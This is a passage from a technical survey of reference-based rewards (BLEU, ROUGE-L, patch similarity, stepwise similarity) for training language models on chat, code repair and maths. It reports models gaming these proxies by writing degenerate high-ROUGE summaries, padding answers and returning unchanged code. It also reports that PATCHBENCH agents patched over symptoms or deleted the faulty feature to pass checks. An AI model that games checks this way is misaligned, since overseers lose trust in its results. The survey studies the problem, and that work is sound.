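The imitating critic did harm because its examples described artificial mistakes, which weren't necessarily the ones GPT-3 made. The new reward undid that harm but barely beat a fixed instruction. On summaries, it raised ROUGE-L from 50.7 to 52.6, a modest gain on one of the scores the critic was trained to raise. Akyürek and colleagues also warn that such a critic could stop producing ordinary language if odd strings happened to work well as prompts for GPT-3, though they saw little sign of this.

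Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*. They fine-tuned a model on human code-review comments, then continued training with reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward was the cosine similarity between the model's comment and the reviewer's. In another, a code-editing model edited the code based on the comment, and the reward was the overlap between the edited code and the programmer's fix, measured with a variant of BLEU for code.

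Training with the cosine reward raised the first version's average cosine from 0.18 to 0.29. But the second version, which was rewarded for the fix, ended up closer to the human comments in wording. The median BLEU against them was 7.05 before reinforcement learning, 7.68 with the cosine reward and 8.67 with the reward for the fix. This may be because a comment has to name the specific change to help the editor, and reviewers often name it too, while a cosine rewards being on the same topic. A judge model found the second version's comments more useful than the original model's in 70% of 1,000 comparisons and less useful in 25%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues didn't run this test on the cosine version, so the evidence that it was less useful is indirect.

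Most later work replaces overlap with a check on the revised answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic of computer programs on whether the revised program works when run, using no human critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) samples several revisions per critique and rewards the critic by how often a judge prefers them to the original answer. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic both for judging the original solution correctly and for the success of the revision. The two-stage training in *Critique-RL* (2025) raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 36.9% at the start to 49.5% after revision, compared with 44.2% using a critic that had only supervised fine-tuning.

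The two kinds of reward fail on different critiques:

| The critique | Reward for matching | Reward for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| names a real fault that the annotator missed | none | high, if the editor can fix it |
| names a real fault that the editor can't fix | high, if the annotator named it | none |
| repeats the annotator's general complaint | high | low, because the editor has little to act on |
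| gives the corrected answer without explaining the fault | low or none | high |

An effect reward also depends on what the editor could have done alone. In the sorting task, the critique "Improve the answer." would have earned almost as much reward as a trained critic's critiques, so a fair reward would subtract the improvement the editor makes without help. The method also needs a reliable way to check the revision. Tests can do this for programs, but another judge model usually has to check an essay or a piece of advice, with the same risk of reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

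## Does rewarding overlap with a reference improve open-ended answers?

A developer can also skip the critic and reward the policy directly for resembling a reference. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but a request for advice or a story has many good answers, and a reference shows only one. Two studies from 2025 trained small models with this kind of reward. In one, BLEU was nearly as good a reward as a model trained on human preferences. In the other, rewarding ROUGE-L or BERTScore lowered answer quality.

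### Earlier training on BLEU and ROUGE

Overlap scores were among the first rewards used to train text generators. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which traces the history of reward models, these rewards led to text that scored well but didn't read fluently.

Reinforcement learning on an overlap score can raise the score without improving human ratings. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), researchers trained a translation system with supervised learning, then with reinforcement learning on BLEU. The second stage raised BLEU for English to French from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale of 0 to 6. The raters compared only 500 sentences, and the gain in BLEU may have been too small for them to notice. Even so, the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's own translation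 data.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found a clearer conflict between score and quality. They trained a model to summarise news articles, first by supervised learning and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. At each step, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

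| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE wrote the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .", yet its ROUGE-1 was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. Words that are likely to occur in the reference can raise ROUGE even when they don't form a sentence. When the reward was ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

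Adding next-word prediction to the training objective solved the readability problem. The model trained on both had a lower ROUGE-L than the model trained on the reward alone, but raters gave it the best scores for readability and relevance.

Output can also improve while its overlap with the reference falls. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared BLEU with BLEURT, a learned metric, as rewards for translation. Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU from 30.2 to 28.9 for German to English and from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese to English. But human evaluators found that the translations left out less of the meaning, though results for overall adequacy were mixed.

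### BLEU as a reward for chat models

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, returned to BLEU with modern language models. They first tested whether it agrees with people's preferences between chat answers, using 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had other language models write references for each prompt, then checked how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU.

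With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1%, and two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6% (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one). With a single reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. In one example, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The better answer gives the right figure, 6.1 billion, under a label for each language. The reference contains the same figure and labels, so the better answer gets a BLEU of 0.18 and the worse one 0.10.

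BLEU's agreement with users depended on the reference. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. Agreement was lowest on maths and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different.

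The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started mainly from base models, which have had no fine-tuning, but Llama 3.1 was too weak for this, so they first gave it some supervised fine-tuning. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they chose the 5,000 where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. People wrote a little under half of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

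| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

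Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, and slightly better on Llama. The comparison with a random reward shows that GRPO alone doesn't produce the gain. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references did at least as well as BLEU on both Qwen models when it ran for the same number of steps. BLEU can therefore teach a base model to answer, but these results don't show that it teaches more than supervised fine-tuning does.

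Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which model had written each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model-trained one's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the 52.5% doesn't mean that the second researcher preferred the BLEU-trained model more often. The two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on the pairs where both had a preference.

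A separate test used VeriScore, a program that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. The BLEU-trained model scored higher than both the reward-model-trained model and the supervised model on two sets of questions, and matched the reward-model-trained model on a third. VeriScore does not check whether the claims answer the question.

After training with BLEU as the reward, the 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 7B model began 27.1% that way. Chang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be reward hacking, because the phrase appears in fewer than 1% of the references and so could rarely raise BLEU. The Qwen models trained with a reward model began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!". The researchers suggest that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's pre-training.

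GRPO could teach a model to open with "Certainly!" because it reinforces every word of a high-scoring output, including words that didn't contribute to the score. The untrained base model sometimes ignored the question, as when it responded to a request for headlines with a programming exercise. If outputs that begin with "Certainly!" are more likely to answer the question, training will reinforce the word along with the answer. The researchers removed such openers before the human comparison, so the ratings don't show whether people found them annoying.

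### ROUGE-L and BERTScore on tuned models

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) started from the developer's instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and used GRPO to train separate models on ROUGE-L, on BERTScore and on their own scorer, PrefBERT. The prompts were questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and instructions written to fit existing web documents. Yapei Chang, a member of this team, also led the BLEU study.

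PrefBERT is a small language model with 150 million parameters. It takes a reference and an answer and predicts how a rater would score the answer from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. Because it doesn't calculate similarity by a fixed formula, a copy of the reference isn't guaranteed the top score. They also used GRM for comparison, a reward model about 20 times as large that needs no reference.

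GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers on a five-point scale. Four of the researchers also rated answers from the 3B models to 150 prompts.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's tuning | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM reward | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
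| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 rated the models worse after training with either ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward, and the drop was larger for the smaller model. Human ratings show almost no change at 3B, and even the direction is uncertain. There are no human ratings for the 1.5B models. The overall human scores don't match the scores for the three datasets, since PrefBERT's overall 3.36 is lower than its score on any of them. Averaging the three datasets equally gives 3.27 for the untrained model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L, 3.18 for BERTScore and 3.55 for PrefBERT.

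The models trained on similarity also tended to give generic answers. When asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, they defined each term but didn't group or compare them. The ROUGE-L model repeated 8.6% of its word pairs, up from 4.7% before training. Li and colleagues suspect that the scores gave too weak a signal, since ROUGE-L rose by only about 0.05 during training. But GRPO rescales small differences in reward, and a weak signal alone should have left the 1.5B model's rating about where it started. Instead, the rating fell by 0.6 with ROUGE-L and 0.7 with BERTScore.

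PrefBERT also has weaknesses. The 3B model trained with it used Markdown formatting in 81% of answers, up from 29% before training, which may have raised the judges' ratings. When asked to describe Jagadeesh Kanna in three sentences, the trained model called him the founder of an online furniture company, while both the untrained model and a much larger Qwen model described a film actor. Li and colleagues present the trained model's answer as an improvement in following instructions, but it looks more like the model copied the style of a good answer, writing confidently and in detail about what may be the wrong career.

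### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least six ways, and no experiment has varied all of them.

| Possible cause | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Mainly BLEU | ROUGE-L or BERTScore | Tested for BERTScore, on a base model |
| Starting model | Mostly base models | Already tuned | Partly tested, on another model family |
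| References | Mixed human and model answers | Reddit answers, web documents, older model answers | Partly tested |
| Prompts | The 5,000 hardest of 50,000 | About 29,500, not chosen for difficulty | Tested on a base model only |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4, shown the reference | Inferred |
| Amount of training | 40,000 sampled outputs | 118,000 sampled outputs | Inferred |

The choice of score alone can't explain the conflict. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 hard prompts and five references each, Chang and colleagues trained one copy of the 7B base model with BERTScore and another with BLEU. Both averaged 44.2, about ten points above the base model. So BERTScore can improve a base model, even though it didn't improve the tuned models in the other study.

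The best evidence about the starting model comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, they used the BLEU reward as a baseline for their own method. They trained base and tuned models on the same kind of data, with references from GPT-4o mini. Their scores are averages over five benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen2.5-7B base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned |
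|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |

Using BLEU as the reward greatly improved both base models but made the tuned one slightly worse. Poor references can't explain the decline, because supervised fine-tuning on them improved the same model. A judge's preferences can't explain it either, because the largest drop, from 76.8 to 69.2, was on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions about things like format. The tuned model's score on one chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 34.3 to 39.6. Jiang and colleagues didn't try BLEU on a tuned Qwen model, so the difference between the base and tuned results could also come from the model family.

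The references probably contributed to the fall in ratings in the study by Li and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning on them lowered GPT-4's rating of the 3B model from 3.59 to 2.59. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the Reddit answers, which are casual and sometimes wrong. The results for the 1.5B model fit this explanation. Its rating on the Reddit questions fell by 0.95 with ROUGE-L and 1.27 with BERTScore, but on Alpaca, where an older OpenAI model wrote the references, it fell by about 0.4 with each. For the 3B model, however, the falls were about equal across the datasets. PrefBERT improved both models with the same references, so the references did harm only with certain training methods.

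Chang and colleagues trained the 7B base model on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources. It averaged 45.3 with the original references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's. Gemini's references produced almost no improvement, and length may again be the reason, because they averaged 670 tokens while the policy could write at most 512. For a 670-token reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 300-token answer by about 0.29 and that of a 512-token answer by about 0.73. The policy could therefore more than double its reward by lengthening its answers from 300 to 512 tokens, even if the share of matching phrases stayed the same.

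The choice of prompts mattered about as much. The same model averaged 45.3 when trained on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 when trained on random ones, and 33.4 when trained on the easiest, slightly below its starting score. Li and colleagues didn't select hard prompts, but random prompts still produced a clear gain for a base model, so this difference could explain a smaller improvement more easily than a decline. A tuned model may find most prompts easy, and its results would then be closer to those from the easiest prompts, but nobody has tested this.

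GPT-4's scoring could explain some of the small decline at 3B. It gave the GRM-trained model the highest score of the 3B models, while people gave that model one of the lowest because its answers averaged 710 words. The ROUGE-L and BERTScore models wrote slightly shorter answers than the untrained model and used less Markdown, and GPT-4 may have scored them lower for that. But GPT-4 also saw the reference, which should have raised the scores of answers that resembled it.

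Li and colleagues sampled about three times as many outputs during training as Chang and colleagues did in their main experiment. A proxy can help early in training and do harm later, but they report scores only for the finished models. In the BLEU study, 1,000 hard prompts worked as well as 5,000, so most of the benefit probably came early.

The explanation is likely a combination of the starting model and the references. A base model sometimes changes the subject or answers in the wrong language. Almost any reasonable reference shares more words with a real answer than with these failures, so rewarding overlap rewards answering the question. A tuned model nearly always gives a real answer, so differences in overlap depend more on wording, length and style, and training makes the policy write more like the references. That should help only if the references are better than what the policy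 already writes. Researchers could test this by training the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B with the BLEU reward, once on each study's references, and having the same people rate all four models.

### Each score mostly improves itself

Benchmarks that use overlap scores can make these rewards look better than they are. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, trained a two-billion-parameter IBM model to answer questions about recordings. They ran GRPO with five different rewards, including METEOR, which also compares an answer with a reference.

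| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.1 | 49.1 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| BLEU reward | **44.9** | 68.6 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.8 | **68.9** | 53.5 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| ROUGE-2 reward | 37.8 | 68.6 | **54.2** | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 38.0 | 68.7 | 53.8 | **65.4** | 59.3 |
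| METEOR reward | 37.7 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 62.6 | **70.3** |

Each reward produced the best result on its own score. All five raised every score above the untrained model's, so training brought the answers closer to the references. But the three ROUGE rewards left BLEU and METEOR lower than supervised fine-tuning did. If all the scores measured the same quality, improving one should have improved the others by a similar amount.

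Elmakies and colleagues conclude that BLEU is the best reward because the model trained with it has the highest average score. This holds even when BLEU is left out of the average. But every score measures similarity to the reference, and the study includes no human ratings or tests of correctness. A team that trained a model with ROUGE-L and evaluated it only with ROUGE-L would see a 14-point improvement without learning whether the answers were right.

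### Rewarding selected parts of the reference

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, called RLVRR, compares only selected features of the reference. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and finds keywords for each one in the reference. These make up about 15% of the reference's text. A program then looks for the keywords in the policy's output. The content reward for each key point is

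content = LCS / max(keywords in reference, keywords in output)

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L but counted over keywords, and repeated keywords count each time. The content reward for an answer is the average over its key points. With several references, the method uses the best match for each key point.

For style, the language model writes a few small programs that check features such as length, headings and the number of paragraphs, with a weight for each. The total reward is the average of the content and style scores.

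On the Qwen2.5-3B base model, RLVRR averaged 31.1, compared with 23.8 for BLEU and 30.5 for supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data. It also raised the tuned Llama model's score from 40.9 to 46.3, whereas BLEU had lowered it. A reward based on a reference can therefore help a tuned model if it measures the right features. The choice of keywords explains only part of the improvement. The 3B base model still averaged 27.0 with keywords picked at random, and it averaged 28.3 without the style reward.

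The formula's denominator was essential. When the researchers rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared in the output, the model padded its answers, much as the critics rewarded for recall had done. The average fell to 17.8, no better than the 18.1 it reached without any content reward. An answer that goes through a list of three keywords three times gets full marks for coverage, but only 3/9 under RLVRR's formula. Other unnecessary text doesn't lower the content reward, so the style checks on length have to discourage it.

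Other recent projects have met the same problem. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a recording and rewards matches with a list of correct words. According to the paper, the score ignored synonyms, so each extra word could add a match with little penalty, and the model learned to produce long lists. The researchers added length penalties. One multiplies the reward by the length of the correct list divided by the length of the model's list, so an answer with twelve words instead of four keeps only a third of its reward. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) takes a similar precaution. Its reward is SARI, a reference-based score for simplified text, with a steep penalty when an output exceeds the reference by more than five words. The researchers chose SARI only because no reference-free score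 exists for Catalan. *EAPO* (2026) instead makes ROUGE-L one part of the reward, alongside a format check, a model that rates relevance and a language model judge.

None of these length controls makes an overlap score sensitive to whether an answer is true. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks whether Facebook's parent company changed its name. The supervised model and the RLVRR model correctly answer yes. The model trained with a reward model answers no, as does the BLEU-trained model, which then writes about a hundred words on Instagram, WhatsApp and a new brand name supposedly still to be announced. RLVRR's content reward could still miss such an error in other cases. If the keywords were "drug", "safe" and "children", the false sentence from the earlier drug example would get the maximum content reward.

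## Does rewarding resemblance to a reference work for code and reasoning steps?

Developers can often check code and maths answers directly, but these checks are slow or impossible for much real software, and a model learns little from them when all its attempts fail. Several teams have therefore rewarded models for producing output that resembles a known fix or an expert's solution.

### Rewarding a patch for looking like the developer's

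In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B to fix bugs in open-source software. They collected about 11 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model reads the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasons about the problem and writes its edits. A program turns the edits into a patch, a record of the lines to remove and add, and compares it with the patch the developers accepted. The reward does not assess the reasoning. It is −1 if the edits have the wrong format and otherwise the sequence-matching ratio of the two patches, 2M/T. GRPO then compares 16 attempts at each bug.

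The trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people had checked. In February 2025, this was the best published result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. By December, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had reported 43.1% for a model with 14 billion parameters, using a single attempt per issue. Leading models now score far higher.

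The 41.0% score also depended on running code. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches and the tests that helped to choose one. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%. To isolate the effect of training, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing and allowed it a single patch.

| Training | Edits in a valid format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's tuning | 12.2% | 5.4% |
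| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model may come from learning the format. About 44% of the original model's valid edits solved the issue, compared with 36% for the model trained on similarity. This doesn't mean the original model was better at repair, because it probably produced valid edits mostly on easier issues. Format can't explain the lead over supervised fine-tuning, because the two trained models produced valid edits about equally often. But the supervised model learned from synthetic solutions mixed with general data, so the two differed in more than the reward.

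Training on bug fixes also raised the model's score on a maths test from 70.9% to 73.7%, even when the graders ignored answer format, and made it better at predicting a program's output. The model had therefore learned more than what a developer's patch looks like.

### Why an exact match taught less

Wei and colleagues also trained a version that received 1 for reproducing the developer's patch exactly and 0 for any other valid patch. It learned the format about as well as the version with the graded reward but was worse at repair. Its average reward was still about zero when training ended, because it almost never matched a whole patch.

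GRPO can't learn from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. If 16 valid patches all differ from the developer's, the exact-match rule gives each a 0, so every advantage is zero. The sequence-matching ratio might give them scores from 0.2 to 0.6, and training then favours those nearest the developer's patch. This helps if the nearer patches tend to be better, for instance because they edit the right function. The reward can also discourage a correct fix that differs from the developer's, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

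### When returning the input scores well

A bug fix usually leaves most of the code unchanged, so a model can produce something close to the right answer by returning the faulty code. Suppose this function crashes when the list is empty:

```
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    count = len(values)
    return total / count
```

The developer changes the last line to `return total / count if count else 0`. Another correct fix adds two lines at the top, `if not values:` and `return 0`. The table compares each output line by line with the developer's version.

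| Output | Handles an empty list | Similarity of whole functions | Similarity of changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original function, unchanged | No | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Two lines added at the top | Yes | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0 |
| The developer's fix | Yes | 1 | 1 |

When the score compares whole functions, the broken code scores higher than a correct fix that differs from the reference. In a 500-line file with one faulty line, returning the file unchanged would score 0.998. Comparing patches removes this advantage, because unchanged code has an empty patch, which scores 0. But the correct fix also scores 0, although comparing characters would give it some credit.

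Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, wrote a rule against copying into the reward for their Nemotron-Cascade models:

- −1 if the program can't parse the patch
- 0 if the patched code is identical to the original
- 1 if the patch matches the developer's exactly
- otherwise, the probability that a judge model answers yes when asked whether the two patches are similar in meaning

The rule discourages copying only when the model can produce something better. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs can't be parsed and the last returns the code unchanged. The average reward is −0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the copy receives an advantage of about +3.9, and GRPO strongly reinforces it. This should rarely happen with a model that already writes valid patches. All of the team's reward comparisons included the rule, so they don't show how much it helped.

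### Shared text or a judge's opinion?

Wang and colleagues compared their judge model with text overlap as the reward for an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model. They also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero. The figures are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four attempts.

| Reward | Correct files supplied | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
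| Text overlap | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text overlap, zero below 0.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Judge model | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Judge model, zero below 0.5 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

They conclude that overlap scores below 0.5 are an unreliable training signal. This is plausible, since a patch may score 0.3 instead of 0.2 only because it shares more routine code with the reference, and GRPO can magnify such a gap. But the cutoff raised the results for text overlap by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, equivalent to one or two issues out of 500. The share of issues solved at least once in four attempts rose by about a point in each setting. The judge model's lead over plain overlap was also small, at 0.4 and 1.1 points.

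With a cutoff, however, the model learns nothing from a group in which every patch scores below 0.5, because all the rewards become zero. The exact-match reward has the same problem.

The same threshold helped decide which stage of training each bug entered. For three of the four data sources, the larger model DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote eight patches for each bug. If at least four had an overlap above 0.5 with the developer's patch, the bug went into supervised fine-tuning. If fewer did but at least one had some overlap, the bug was kept for reinforcement learning as a harder case. Under this rule, a simple bug with many good fixes can look hard because most of the fixes differ from the developer's. A bug whose attempts share nothing with the developer's patch is dropped, even if some of them work.

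### Rewarding each step of a solution

A small model may fail a hard maths problem on every attempt. A reward for correct final answers then gives every attempt the same score, so GRPO can't learn from the problem. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the individual steps instead. They used 1,000 hard questions, each with a solution by DeepSeek R1 divided into numbered steps. In each training example, the model sees the question and R1's steps so far, then writes the next step. Because the earlier steps come from R1, a mistake the model makes in one step doesn't carry over into later ones.

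Before each step, the model reasons in a private section that doesn't affect the reward. The reward is the sequence-matching ratio between the model's step and the expert's, or −1 if the format is wrong. The model can therefore reach the expert's step through different reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the expert's reasoning trains it to reproduce that reasoning word for word.

The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of competition-level maths problems.

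| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's tuning | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's solutions | 16.3 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to each step | 26.9 |
| Similarity to each step, then reward for a correct answer | 28.3 |

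(The paper gives 27.6 for stepwise similarity, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

Imitating the expert word for word did much more harm than any similarity reward. The advantage of stepwise similarity over the other rewards is less certain. Averaged over 32 attempts, it scored 2.1 points higher than the final-answer reward on AIME 2024, but 0.5 and 0.3 points lower on two other contests. Another method, which starts the model near the end of the expert's solution and works backwards, rewarding only the final answer, averaged 26.6.

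The gain also depended on discarding questions whose sampled steps all had nearly the same similarity score. GRPO would otherwise have magnified the small differences between those scores. Without this filter, the stepwise method averaged 24.7, about the same as the untrained model.

A similarity score still doesn't measure whether a step is right. If the expert writes "x = 12", the wrong step "x = 13" shares five of its six characters and scores 0.83, while the correct step "12 = x" scores 0.50. This may be why the best result came from adding a second stage that rewarded correct answers. Training on similarity can get a weak model to succeed on some attempts, and the second stage can then reinforce those attempts.

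Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 expert sessions divided into 134,000 steps. The reward covered only the command the expert ran, not the explanation before it. When given the correct files, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 14.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues after this training, up from 5.8%. A model fine-tuned from the same starting point with supervised learning solved 8.4%, but it was trained on a different set of expert sessions, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

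### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried scoring the part that the stepwise method leaves free. They trained models on multiple-choice medical questions built from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. Each question follows a path of linked facts through the graph. One of their rewards compared the set of words in the model's reasoning, A, with the set in a reference explanation by a stronger model, B:

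similarity = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B)

They multiplied this similarity by a repetition penalty. Since a set counts each word once, repeating a word couldn't have raised the similarity. The penalty discourages degenerate text, but it doesn't stop a model from copying the reference's habitual phrases.

Another reward measured how many of the words naming the path's diseases, drugs and other entities appeared in the reasoning. This is also text overlap, but like keyword rewards for chat answers, it counts only terms relevant to the question and ignores style. It doesn't check whether the model connects the terms correctly.

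Kansal and Jha judged the path reward more effective and warned that rewarding similarity to an explanation encourages the model to copy its style. Their experiments only partly support this. In the first set of experiments, they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3 8B, which began at 65.0% accuracy. Every run also rewarded the correct answer.

| Training questions | Correct answer only | With word-set similarity | With path terms |
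|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| 24,660 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Adding either word-set similarity or path terms gave worse results than rewarding correct answers alone, and word-set similarity beat path terms in two of the three comparisons. Path terms helped only after supervised fine-tuning and with a larger penalty for wrong answers, where adding them raised accuracy from 79.5% to 82.2%. No run at this stage added word-set similarity alone. Combining all the rewards, including one for the appearance of orderly reasoning, lowered accuracy to 55.2%, but that result doesn't show which rewards caused the drop.

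The similarity reward may have been more harmful because GRPO compared only two answers per question. If both were correct, a slight difference in wording would determine which one the model learned from, and would affect training as strongly as a difference in correctness.

The path reward could also outweigh the reward for the answer. In the final version, a right answer added 0.1 to the score and a wrong one subtracted 1, while the path terms could add as much as 1.5. A wrong answer that named every entity would therefore score 0.5, more than a right answer that named none.

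### Similar patches can be wrong, and correct ones different

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 tasks to test how well AI agents repair security flaws. It measures similarity to a reference patch with a score that combines BLEU on the changed lines with a comparison of the surrounding code's structure. The researchers point out that a patch can be correct without scoring high, and that a high score does not guarantee correctness. OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59.2% of the tasks, yet none of its patches scored above 0.75, the researchers' threshold for a close match.

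In one reported flaw, a single wrong number in a compiler causes a crash much later, when the compiled program runs. A patch that substituted another wrong number would look almost identical to the developer's fix.

The reference can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues found an official fix that only changed how a testing program read its input. This stopped the reported crash but left the flaw in place. A similarity reward would give the highest score to a model that reproduced this fix.

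A model may also have seen the reference before. On an older benchmark built from public vulnerabilities, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' fixes. Shen and colleagues treat this as a sign of memorisation, though some flaws may have only one obvious fix. When they moved flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, the share fell to between 0% and 1.4%. The flaws in the new tasks were also harder to locate, so the fall doesn't measure memorisation alone. Still, training on old public fixes could reward a model for recalling patches instead of working them out.

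Weak tests have a similar problem. Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the crash on the input supplied with the task, but only 45.3% of tasks passed the full checks, which used many more inputs and also tested whether the program still worked normally. Agents often added a check at the point of the crash instead of repairing the cause, and one agent deleted the feature that contained the fault. The full checks also missed some errors. In a manual review of two agents, about 7% of the patches that passed had only partly fixed the cause.

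### Where tests are scarce

The main argument for rewarding similarity is that it requires only the text of a known fix. Running a patch requires a working copy of the project, the right versions of the software it depends on, and tests that reach the bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the resources needed to run many separate environments had limited earlier training to about 10,000 distinct bugs. Even for self-contained competition programs, they needed 1,172 seconds to check one batch of 1,024 outputs, or 416 seconds after making the process more efficient.

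Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, make the same argument about fixing security flaws, where large datasets often lack both tests and the means to build the software. They object to plain string similarity because it penalises valid fixes that are worded differently. They also doubt judge models, which often fail to distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. NVIDIA's judge was given the developer's patch for comparison, which should make the task easier.

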